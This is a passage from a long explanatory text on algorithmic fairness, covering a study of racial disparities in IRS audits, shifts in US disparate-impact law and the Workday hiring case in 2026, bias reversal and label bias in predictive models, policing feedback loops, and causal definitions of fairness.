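The IRS audited Black taxpayers at a rate 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than other taxpayers, when the overall audit rate was only about 0.5 per cent. It audited people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes, more often than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers were more likely to claim it. But that explained only about a fifth of the gap in the study's main breakdown. Roughly 70 per cent arose because the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants.

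The IRS selects most claimants' returns for audit automatically, without race as an input, so Elzayn and colleagues consider disparate treatment unlikely. Differences in how much tax people underpaid don't explain the gap either, because the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants who had underpaid by a similar amount.

#### The choice that produced it

The researchers then treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45 per cent of them, the IRS's actual rate. They ranked people by the total tax they had underpaid, or by how much they had overclaimed in refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. They tried each ranking with both the true amount and a model's prediction of it. The rates below use the weighted estimate.

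| Method of selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% | 1.96 |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | 1.08 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | 1.75 |

The gap reverses when the objective changes from finding overclaimed credits to finding the largest underpayments. The largest underpayments usually come from people who hide business income and so appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits usually involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. The researchers estimate that 27 per cent of Black claimants' returns contain this error, compared with 16 per cent of other claimants' returns. They suggest that lower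 marriage rates among Black claimants contribute, because the rules can stop someone who helps to support an unmarried partner's child from claiming that child.

We can divide the IRS's 1.96-point gap as Kleinberg and colleagues propose, using audit rates instead of average scores. If the proper aim is to find underpaid tax, the starting gap is −0.89 points. Switching the objective to overclaimed credits adds 1.97 points, by far the largest component, and having to predict those overclaims adds 0.67. The last 0.21 is the difference between the simulated model and whatever the IRS actually does.

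Prediction errors still matter. For instance, the IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a taxpayer can claim a child, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack information about the father. A model may count this missing information as a sign of an improper claim.

The main weakness is that the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so the researchers had to publish results from a stand-in. The stand-in is probably close to the real method, because government documents describe the main programme for choosing these returns as a search for people who don't qualify for refundable credits, and the stand-in with that objective produces nearly the same gap.

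With a new objective, claimants with substantial business income would also rise from 3 to 93 per cent of the audits in the simulation. Auditing one of them costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The extra underpayment detected would exceed the extra cost, but with its present staff the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants. Congress and the IRS still have to decide what tax audits are for. An agency that wanted mainly to police credits could defend its present objective and still correct the prediction errors.

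### American law in late 2026

The tax study found a disparate impact without disparate treatment, and American federal policy has turned against such claims. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), dated 23 April 2025, declares a policy "to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible, as the National Association of Realtors reports in *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. The order directs agencies to give such enforcement low priority and the attorney general to consider whether federal authority overrides state laws on the subject. In December 2025 the Justice Department issued a rule that effectively ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*.

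On 9 June 2026 the department's legal advisers, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), went further and concluded that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional under Title VII, the employment law behind *Griggs*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles discrimination at work, had asked for the opinion. The Justice Department said the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination, because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever they intended.

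JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) reports that the opinion also rejects the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. That rule generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Under the opinion, JURIST reports, employees would have to trace a particular disparity to a particular policy and show that another option would work just as well. An auditor with full records could supply both kinds of proof for an algorithm, but an applicant would struggle to supply either without those records.

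The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion that disparate impact liability is unconstitutional does not repeal Title VII. The office acknowledges that the Supreme Court read disparate impact into the statute and that Congress acquiesced when it amended the law in 1991. Private claims therefore remain available unless courts rule otherwise, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory notes in *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*. Employers now have conflicting signals about whether to keep testing hiring tools for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). An employer that stops testing may later lack the evidence to defend itself against a private claim.

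In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, took the opposite position in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable and that executive orders and agency memoranda cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new obligations, but in it they tell employers and lenders in those states to expect enforcement.

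Federal agencies took a similar view as recently as April 2024. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), issued with the EEOC and other agencies, said that existing discrimination law applies to automated systems. It also cited a warning from the consumer finance regulator that a lender can't excuse a violation by saying its model is complex. The statement had no legal force of its own, but the statutes behind it still cover decisions by software. It is out of date as a guide to federal enforcement of disparate impact, since Bloomberg Government reports that the Justice Department and the EEOC have dropped that theory.

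#### Mobley v. Workday

The leading private case is against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

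In July 2024 a federal court in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. It dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 it allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age-discrimination claim. Suppliers of such tools therefore can't assume that only their customers are responsible.

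Workday later argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. At a June 2026 hearing, the judge called this position "odd" for a company based in the state and suggested that it would instead expose Workday to the laws of every other state and country, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The same month, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a federal judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. The decision lets the claims proceed but doesn't establish that the software discriminated.

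### Using sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

Auditors in Europe often need data on race, religion or health to compare groups, but EU data protection law prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act also lets providers of high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring, use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

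A provider that uses specially protected data to correct bias must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit reuse and access, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, and keep it from other parties. It must record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Sex and age are not in the specially protected categories, so ordinary data protection rules govern their use.

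Under the original Act, this provision would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data for bias audits to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. A company planning such an audit should check the current text of the Act on both points before collecting any data.

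## When a model copies past bias and when it does not

A model trained on data from a biased sample often does not reproduce the bias. Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out* that a model can favour the group that past decision-makers treated worse. The result depends on what the model predicts and which people it learns from. Many people nevertheless assume that a model trained on biased records will reproduce the bias, and Zuiderveen Borgesius applies this both to biased samples and to data that record discriminatory decisions, as at St George's.

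### Three models from the same searches

Rambachan and Roth start with a police officer deciding whether to search a pedestrian. The officer sees traits that go on the form (X), such as age and place, and others that don't (U), such as how nervous the person seems. R is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones, and Y is 1 if the person has contraband. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer and each search costs c. A biased officer gets an extra payoff τ from searching a Black pedestrian, and so searches when

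Pr(Y = 1 | X, U, R) ≥ c − τR.

This is a double standard in Becker's sense.

Take Black pedestrians who all have the same recorded traits. Half look unsuspicious, and 5 per cent of them carry contraband. The other half look suspicious, and 20 per cent of them do. Unbiased officers search anyone whose risk is above 10 per cent, which means only the suspicious half. Biased officers search everyone. A developer who never sees U could train three different models on the results:

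| What the model predicts | People it learns from | Prediction after unbiased searches | Prediction after biased searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | Those searched | 20% | 12.5% |
| A search | Everyone stopped | 50% | 100% |
| A search that finds contraband | Everyone stopped | 10% | 12.5% |

The first model rates Black pedestrians as less risky when the officers were biased against them. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It happens because biased officers also search people who look harmless, and these people bring down the average. In general, the model's prediction for people with recorded traits x and race r is

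μ(x, r) + E[U* | U* ≥ c − τr − μ(x, r)],

where μ(x, r) is their true average risk and U* is how far the unrecorded signs move one person's risk above or below it. A larger τ lowers the cut-off for Black pedestrians, so the second term shrinks. Nothing changes for white pedestrians.

The other two models inherit the bias. A model of the search decision learns how readily officers search. Franglen used the same kind of label at St George's, and developers of hiring software still often do. The third model counts everyone the officers didn't search as having no contraband, so more searches of Black pedestrians mean more recorded finds, even if nobody's behaviour has changed. Some medical models do the equivalent by treating untested patients as healthy.

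The same reasoning applies when bias leads to fewer records. As in the outcome test, Black applicants hired under a higher standard are unusually good, so a model trained on employees' performance will rate Black applicants highly. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) gives bail as another example. If judges release Black defendants only when they are especially safe, a model will learn that released Black defendants are safe. Conversely, if a college favours one group by admitting weaker applicants from it, a model trained on its students' grades may underrate that group.

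### When reversal happens

Reversal requires outcomes that are missing for the people not selected, and three further conditions.

- The decision-maker must use relevant information that isn't in the data. Without it, people with the same file have the same risk, and the model predicts that risk correctly however biased the searches were.
- The recorded outcome must be accurate for every group.
- The bias must act through the threshold. Rambachan and Roth allow for random errors in officers' judgement, under some technical conditions, but warn that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group, could lead to different results.

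These conditions may not hold for New York's bail judges, so any reversal there could be weak. Arnold and colleagues estimated that judges had less precise signals about Black defendants, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that whatever judges noticed beyond the file made their decisions worse on average.

Leaving race out of the model makes the result harder to predict. If the other inputs reveal race perfectly, leaving it out changes nothing. If they don't, the bias can mainly affect predictions for a group other than the one it targeted. Suppose biased officers search extra Black pedestrians, who come from a mostly white neighbourhood. The searches that find nothing lower the predicted risk for everyone there, so most of the people who benefit are white.

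Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on New York's pedestrian stops from 2008 to 2013, using only stops of Black and white people that led to a search. They treated the officer's stated reasons for the stop as the unrecorded information. They used half of the searches to estimate each person's risk. In the other half, they undid the searches of people whose risk was below a chosen threshold, as if the officers had let them go, and trained the three models on what remained. They repeated this with increasingly unequal thresholds, always keeping half of the searches.

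As the simulated officers became more biased against Black pedestrians, the contraband model placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskiest half, and the other two models placed more there. This shows that the theory works with realistic data and a finite sample. It can't show that real officers' bias took this form, because Rambachan and Roth set the thresholds themselves.

### Favourable predictions can still be wrong

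A model that reverses past bias still makes inaccurate predictions. Suppose applicants with identical CVs fall into three equal-sized groups, whose members have a 40, 60 or 80 per cent chance of doing the job well. A manager can tell the groups apart in interviews, and hires white applicants whose chance is above 50 per cent but Black applicants only if theirs is above 70 per cent.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
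|---|---|---|
| True average chance of success | 60% | 60% |
| Average among those hired, which the model predicts | 70% | 80% |

The model overrates both groups, and it overrates Black applicants by twice as much. More bias in the original hiring would make these predictions more favourable to Black applicants and less accurate.

In the search example, the model trained on biased searches makes wrong predictions for white pedestrians. If they have the same mix of risks as Black pedestrians, the model predicts a 20 per cent chance of carrying contraband for white pedestrians and the correct 12.5 per cent for Black pedestrians. A rule to search everyone above 15 per cent would then single out white pedestrians, although both groups carry contraband equally often.

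Reversal is also only a comparison between more and less biased training data. A model trained on biased searches may still be unfair to Black pedestrians for other reasons, but Rambachan and Roth argue that the same model trained on unbiased searches would have been even harsher toward them.

### Models trained on human ratings

Admissions offices and employers often have no good measure of success, so they train models on past ratings. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how much bias such models pick up. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They added an average of b points to men's scores, subtracted the same from women's, and trained models on the altered scores.

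The models didn't receive the applicant's gender as an input. They received test scores and other structured data, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software computes to represent a text. The texts were CVs, essays, transcripts and reference letters. Isley and colleagues also made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The average difference between a model's scores for the two versions should be

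bias = baseline + 2b × (p_m − p_f),

where p_m and p_f are the average probabilities, judging from the embeddings, that the male and female versions came from a man. If the embeddings carried no trace of gender, the last term would be zero and the model would not inherit the added bias. In fact the difference was 0.91, so the model inherits about nine-tenths of it. Given one man and one woman, a model using the embeddings could tell which was which 99.6 per cent of the time.

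The baseline was −0.64 points (± 0.56), a slight advantage for women before Isley and colleagues added any bias. With b = 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 1.82, or about 1.2 points in men's favour.

A baseline gap can arise even if the ratings are fair. If women on the course more often have experience in public service, and the embeddings capture that experience poorly, the model will use signs of gender to fill in what is missing. Isley and colleagues suggest that this could explain why an internal hiring tool at Amazon marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Most accounts attribute the penalty to biased hiring in the past, and we can't tell from the penalty alone which explanation is right.

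### Health costs as a measure of illness

Rambachan and Roth exclude label bias from their theorem. In policing, label bias would arise if officers planted evidence on Black pedestrians or ignored evidence against white ones. It can also arise without dishonesty, as in the best-known case, which involves accurate insurance records.

American health systems use software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if their risk score was at or above the 97th percentile, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

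The software didn't use race, but at the 97th percentile of its risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

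The developer had trained the software to predict medical costs in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked the scores' calibration against cost, the label, would have found little wrong. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

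They then trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

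Each model is best at predicting what it was trained to predict, but the models differ only modestly in accuracy and much more in who gets help. Doctors' discretion corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Changing the label to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues then began working with the company, unpaid, on a better label for a future version.

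*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national data show that the problem was not confined to that centre. Other products could easily have the same problem, since an industry review of ten widely used algorithms judged them all by how well they predicted cost. Researchers have since used the case to test ways of catching a bad label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method called AEquity, which identified the least biased of the three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data.

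Some hospitals and insurers may not want to replace cost as the label. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that cost could be the right target for those trying to maximise profit, and wrong only for society. In that case the developer has made no technical mistake, and a better measure of health won't help unless a regulator or customer insists on it.

### Why more information can make a model worse

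Developers usually give a model every input they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. This can backfire when the label is biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains why, using models that predict arrest as a stand-in for crime.

In a hypothetical example, two people each have two past arrests, but one is from a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other is from a lightly policed one.

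| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that an offence leads to arrest | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
| Past offences this implies | 4 | 8 |
| Expected future offences | 5 | 7 |
| Expected future arrests | 2.5 | 1.75 |

Past behaviour is an imperfect guide to future behaviour, so both people's offence counts move towards an average of six and end up closer together. A model that uses the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first person. A judge who reads that score as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that the first person is more likely to offend than the second. A model that uses only the arrest record would rate them equally, which is closer to the truth.

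Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, X the inputs already in the model and Z the one under consideration. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, and

E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]

have opposite signs, or the second is zero, then leaving Z out makes the predictions of Y more accurate (in mean squared error), provided that Z would have changed the predictions at all. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, extra inputs generally help, as developers expect.

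The developer can calculate the first covariance from the data, but not the second, because it involves the true outcome, which the developer doesn't have. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show this problem with 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another on those plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who really reoffended, so they simulated reoffending under different assumptions. The simpler model predicted crime better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Nobody can tell from the arrest data which assumption is right.

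The health data allow a direct test because they include both cost and illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic version that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which imitates the real records. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and the other with only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. So a developer who has only a poor label can sometimes reduce the harm by choosing inputs carefully, though a better label is the more direct solution.

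### When the model creates its own data

Once an organisation acts on a model's predictions, those actions affect the next set of training data. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that decides where to send patrols based on past crime records. They reduced the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls:

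1. Draw a ball, and send the officer to the area of that colour.
2. Put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.
3. Repeat the next day.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to area A and 11 per cent of visits to area B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the patrols eventually approaches 100 per cent. Even if the two areas have equal crime, the split settles at a random level that depends on which balls were in the urn at the start, and the model never learns that the areas are alike. An area without a patrol adds no crimes to the records, so the software in effect counts unseen crimes as zero and uses that count to decide where to send the next patrol.

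Residents' crime reports don't depend on where police patrol, so including them in the data weakens the feedback loop. Suppose the crime rate is 10 per cent in area A and 30 per cent in the other area, so that A has a quarter of the crime. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, A will get about 18 per cent of the patrols if residents' reports make up half the weight in the data, and 5 per cent if they make up a tenth.

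The evidence for such loops in real cities comes mostly from simulations. In 2016 Lum and Isaac simulated the use of PredPol, a commercial program, on drug crime in Oakland, and found that it repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared such software in Baltimore with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers wherever past crime was densest. Both methods produced feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, the predictive software was more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster. In some versions the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias in one city does not reliably predict its direction in another.

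Semsar and colleagues also describe a randomised trial by Brantingham and colleagues, which found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The result is reassuring about the short term, but the trial didn't examine what happens as the software keeps retraining on its own results.

In lending, the loop can preserve the mistake of underrating a group, because the lender may refuse everyone in the group and never see whether they would have repaid. A lender that overrates a group will make the loans, see the defaults and correct its estimate. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that naive methods for keeping decisions fair over time can fail when outcomes are seen only after a favourable decision.

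### Diagnosing a training set

Before training a model, a developer should establish what the label records, which people are in the sample, and who produced each.

| Training data | Who produced the label | Who chose the sample | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission decisions on all applicants | Selectors | Applicants | Copies the selectors' bias |
| Repayment by past borrowers | Borrowers | Loan officers | May reverse the officers' bias |
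| Medical costs of insured patients | Patients, doctors and insurers | Insurers | Copies unequal access to care |
| Crimes found on patrol | Police | The model, through earlier patrols | Can magnify small differences |
| Rearrests of released defendants | Police | Judges | May copy police bias and reverse judges' bias |

In the last row, two biases against the same group have opposite effects on the model's risk estimates. Judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard for release, which leads the model to understate their risk. Police arrest them more readily, which leads it to overstate their risk. These errors may partly cancel, but the files don't show by how much. If the model predicted missed court dates instead, the remaining bias would come mainly from how judges chose whom to release.

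## Causal definitions of fairness and the decisions they allow

When both police and judges are biased, we can't tell from rearrest records alone how much each bias contributes. Problems like this lead many researchers to define discrimination by its causes. Under a causal definition, a decision is fair if the person's group had no effect on it, or affected it only for acceptable reasons.

### What the records cannot distinguish

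Equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration all depend only on recorded data. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call such criteria observational and prove that none can determine in general whether a person's group influenced a prediction in an unacceptable way. More data would not help, because two different causal processes can produce the same records.

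The lender in the earlier example decides only by district, approving applicants from the north of a city and refusing those from the south. Most members of a religious minority might live in the south because landlords in the north turn them away, or because people who grow up in the south tend to adopt their neighbours' religion. The lender's files could be identical in both cases. In the first case, an applicant's religion led to the refusal by limiting where they could live. In the second, it had no effect, because the applicant would still have lived in the south with a different religion.

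Causal assumptions also determine which factors an analyst should adjust for. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives a hypothetical hiring example in which half the applicants are men, and 99 per cent of the men and 1 per cent of the women have a criminal conviction. Some American states forbid employers to hold convictions against applicants.

| Share hired | With a conviction | Without |
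|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |
| Everyone | 5.95% | 5.15% |

If convictions fell on people at random, the employer would hire 3.5 per cent of those with a conviction and 12.5 per cent of those without. The actual overall hiring rates for the two groups are almost equal because sex affects both convictions and hiring, so the analyst should adjust for sex.

Adjusting for a factor is more contentious when the protected characteristic affects it. A well-known 1975 analysis of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, found that men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) separates the direct effect of gender on admission from its indirect effect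 through choice of department. A university clearly may not use gender directly, but it might be acceptable for admission rates to differ between departments.

Plečko and Bareinboim match the direct effect to the legal category of disparate treatment, and they count indirect effects towards disparate impact unless business necessity justifies them. Nabi and Shpitser point to similar reasoning in a 1996 ruling, in which a federal appeals court asked whether an otherwise identical employee of another race would have received the same treatment.

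### A causal graph for college admissions

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a hypothetical college whose admissions committee sees only each applicant's race and test score. The table lists the arrows in the paper's graph.

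| Variable | Directly affected by |
|---|---|
| Group (G) | – |
| Educational opportunities (E) | G |
| Preparation for college (P) | E |
| Test score (T) | E and P |
| Admission (D) | G and T |
| Graduation (Y) | P and D |

Each variable also depends on background factors outside the graph, such as talent, or luck on the day of the test. An equation such as T = f(E, P, U) gives the score T as a function of opportunities E, preparation P and background factors U.

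Group can affect admission along three paths:

- G → D, if the committee takes race into account
- G → E → T → D, if better-off schools coach pupils for the test or the test has a cultural bias
- G → E → P → T → D, if better opportunities leave applicants better prepared.

The graph is an assumption that someone has to defend, and researchers disagree about what it means for race to cause anything.

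### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that a decision be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group. Everything that group membership affects, such as schooling, changes along with it. In symbols, for an applicant from group g with recorded covariates x,

Pr(D(g) = 1 | X = x, G = g) = Pr(D(g′) = 1 | X = x, G = g),

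where D(g′) is the decision the same applicant would have received as a member of group g′.

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps:

1. **Infer the person's background.** Use the recorded facts to work out the unobserved factors U. (Researchers call this abduction.)
2. **Change the characteristic.** Set the person's group to g′ and leave U as it was.
3. **Recompute.** Work through the equations again to find the new test score and the new decision.

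Suppose belonging to group 1 lowers every test score T by exactly 10 points, so that T = U − 10 in group 1 and T = U in group 0, where U represents the applicant's background. An applicant from group 1 who scores 55 therefore has U = 65 and would have scored 65 in group 0.

| Admission rule | Decision on her actual score of 55 | Decision if she had been in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 60 for everyone | Rejected | Admitted |
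| Cut-off of 50 for group 1 and 60 for group 0 | Admitted | Admitted |

The single cut-off is unfair by this criterion. Cut-offs 10 points apart are fair, because they admit exactly the applicants whose U is at least 60, regardless of group.

A rule that ignores group membership can therefore fail the test, and taking membership into account can make it pass. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge members of this group. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both car colour and race corrects for this, because including race adjusts for the group's preference for red cars.

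Nilforoshan and colleagues note that we can read counterfactual fairness as a formal version of the legal rule against disparate treatment. But the law ordinarily counts separate cut-offs by race as disparate treatment.

Kusner and colleagues also want to keep past discrimination out of predictions. A borrower may default because prejudiced employers refused to hire him. A model that accurately predicts his default would pass on the employers' prejudice. The simplest remedy, which guarantees counterfactual fairness, is to predict only from variables that group membership does not affect, including inferred background factors.

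### Allowing some paths and not others

A definition of fairness that rules out every effect of a protected characteristic can be too strict. In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) considers a transport department that issues driving licences according to predicted accident rates. A severe visual impairment makes people worse drivers, so the prediction for an applicant who has one would change if their sight were better. The department therefore violates counterfactual fairness, although few people would call its decision unfair.

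Beigang suggests allowing a characteristic to influence a prediction only as much as it influences the true outcome. This works in the driving licence example. But it would also let a lender penalise the borrower for the full effect of the employers' prejudice, because that prejudice makes him more likely to default.

Path-specific fairness instead asks someone to judge each path. Let Π be the set of paths judged illegitimate, and let D_Π(g′) be the decision after changing the person's group along those paths only. The criterion is

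E[D_Π(g′) | W] = E[D | W],

where W is some or all of the information in the covariates. If Π contains every path from group to decision and W is all the covariates, this is counterfactual fairness.

To calculate D_Π(g′), the analyst calculates the variables in the graph twice, once with the person's real group and once with the other group. On the second pass, each variable uses the altered values that reach it along paths in Π and the original values of everything else.

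Suppose the 10-point penalty consists of 6 points from weaker preparation and 4 from a lack of coaching. The committee accepts the path through preparation, so the other two paths together must make no difference to the decision. An applicant from group 1 who scored 57 would have scored 61 with the same preparation and the other group's coaching. A single cut-off at 60 is therefore unfair to her, but cut-offs of 56 for group 1 and 60 for the other group are fair.

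Whether a causal path is legitimate depends on the decision. Nabi and Shpitser note that a fitness test may be a legitimate reason to hire fewer women for construction work, but not for accounting. They limit the average effect along the illegitimate paths, for example to zero, and look for the distribution closest to the real one that meets the limit. They then make predictions from this distribution, which represents a hypothetical fairer world. People can also disagree about the causal graph. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, shows that two people with different causal models can reach different verdicts when they apply the same criterion.

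Kilbertus and colleagues simplify the task by labelling variables instead of paths. A variable is resolving if we accept its dependence on the protected characteristic, as we might with an applicant's choice of department at Berkeley. A model shows unresolved discrimination if any path from the characteristic reaches its prediction without passing through a resolving variable. A proxy is a variable, such as a name, that should not affect the prediction.

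Removing a proxy from the model may not be enough. Suppose a foreign-sounding name lowers interview ratings by 3 points. A model that uses the ratings but ignores names still passes on the penalty. One that predicts from

rating + 3N,

where N is 1 for people with such names, cancels it. Changing a name is also much easier to imagine, and to test, than changing a person's race.

### Definitions based on what a decision would lead to

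Another family of definitions leaves the person's group alone and imagines a different decision. Let Y(1) be 1 if an applicant would graduate after being admitted, and Y(0) be 1 if the applicant would graduate after being rejected, perhaps from another college. Counterfactual equalized odds requires

Pr(D = 1 | G = 1, Y(1) = y) = Pr(D = 1 | G = 0, Y(1) = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

This means the college admits the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same share of each group among those who would not. The New York bail study made essentially this comparison among defendants who would commit misconduct if released and among those who would not.

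Nilforoshan and colleagues describe two relatives of this criterion:

- **Counterfactual predictive parity:** among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same in each group.
- **Conditional principal fairness:** the college admits the same share of each group among applicants with the same Y(0), Y(1) and W.

### Policies that every decision-maker would reject

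Nilforoshan and colleagues grant the college complete causal knowledge and ask which decisions the criteria then allow. (Their team includes Gaebler and Goel, who later devised the robust outcome test.) They consider decision-makers who value admitting an applicant with covariates x at

u(x) = Pr(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) + λ × (1 if the applicant is in group 1, otherwise 0).

Group 1 is the under-represented group, and λ, which can be zero or any positive number, measures how much the decision-maker cares about diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy within the same limit on places is better for every decision-maker, whatever their λ.

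This can happen, for example, at a hypothetical college with 200 places and 200 applicants from each of two groups. In group 0, half the applicants have a 90 per cent chance of graduating and half have a 10 per cent chance. In group 1, half have a 70 per cent chance and half have a 30 per cent chance, perhaps because the test is less informative about that group.

| | Admit the stronger half of each group | Best policy with counterfactual equalized odds |
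|---|---|---|
| Admitted from group 0 | 100 strong | 75 strong, 25 weak |
| Admitted from group 1 | 100 strong | 100 strong |
| Would-be graduates admitted, group 0 | 90% | 70% |
| Would-be graduates admitted, group 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Total graduates | 160 | 140 |

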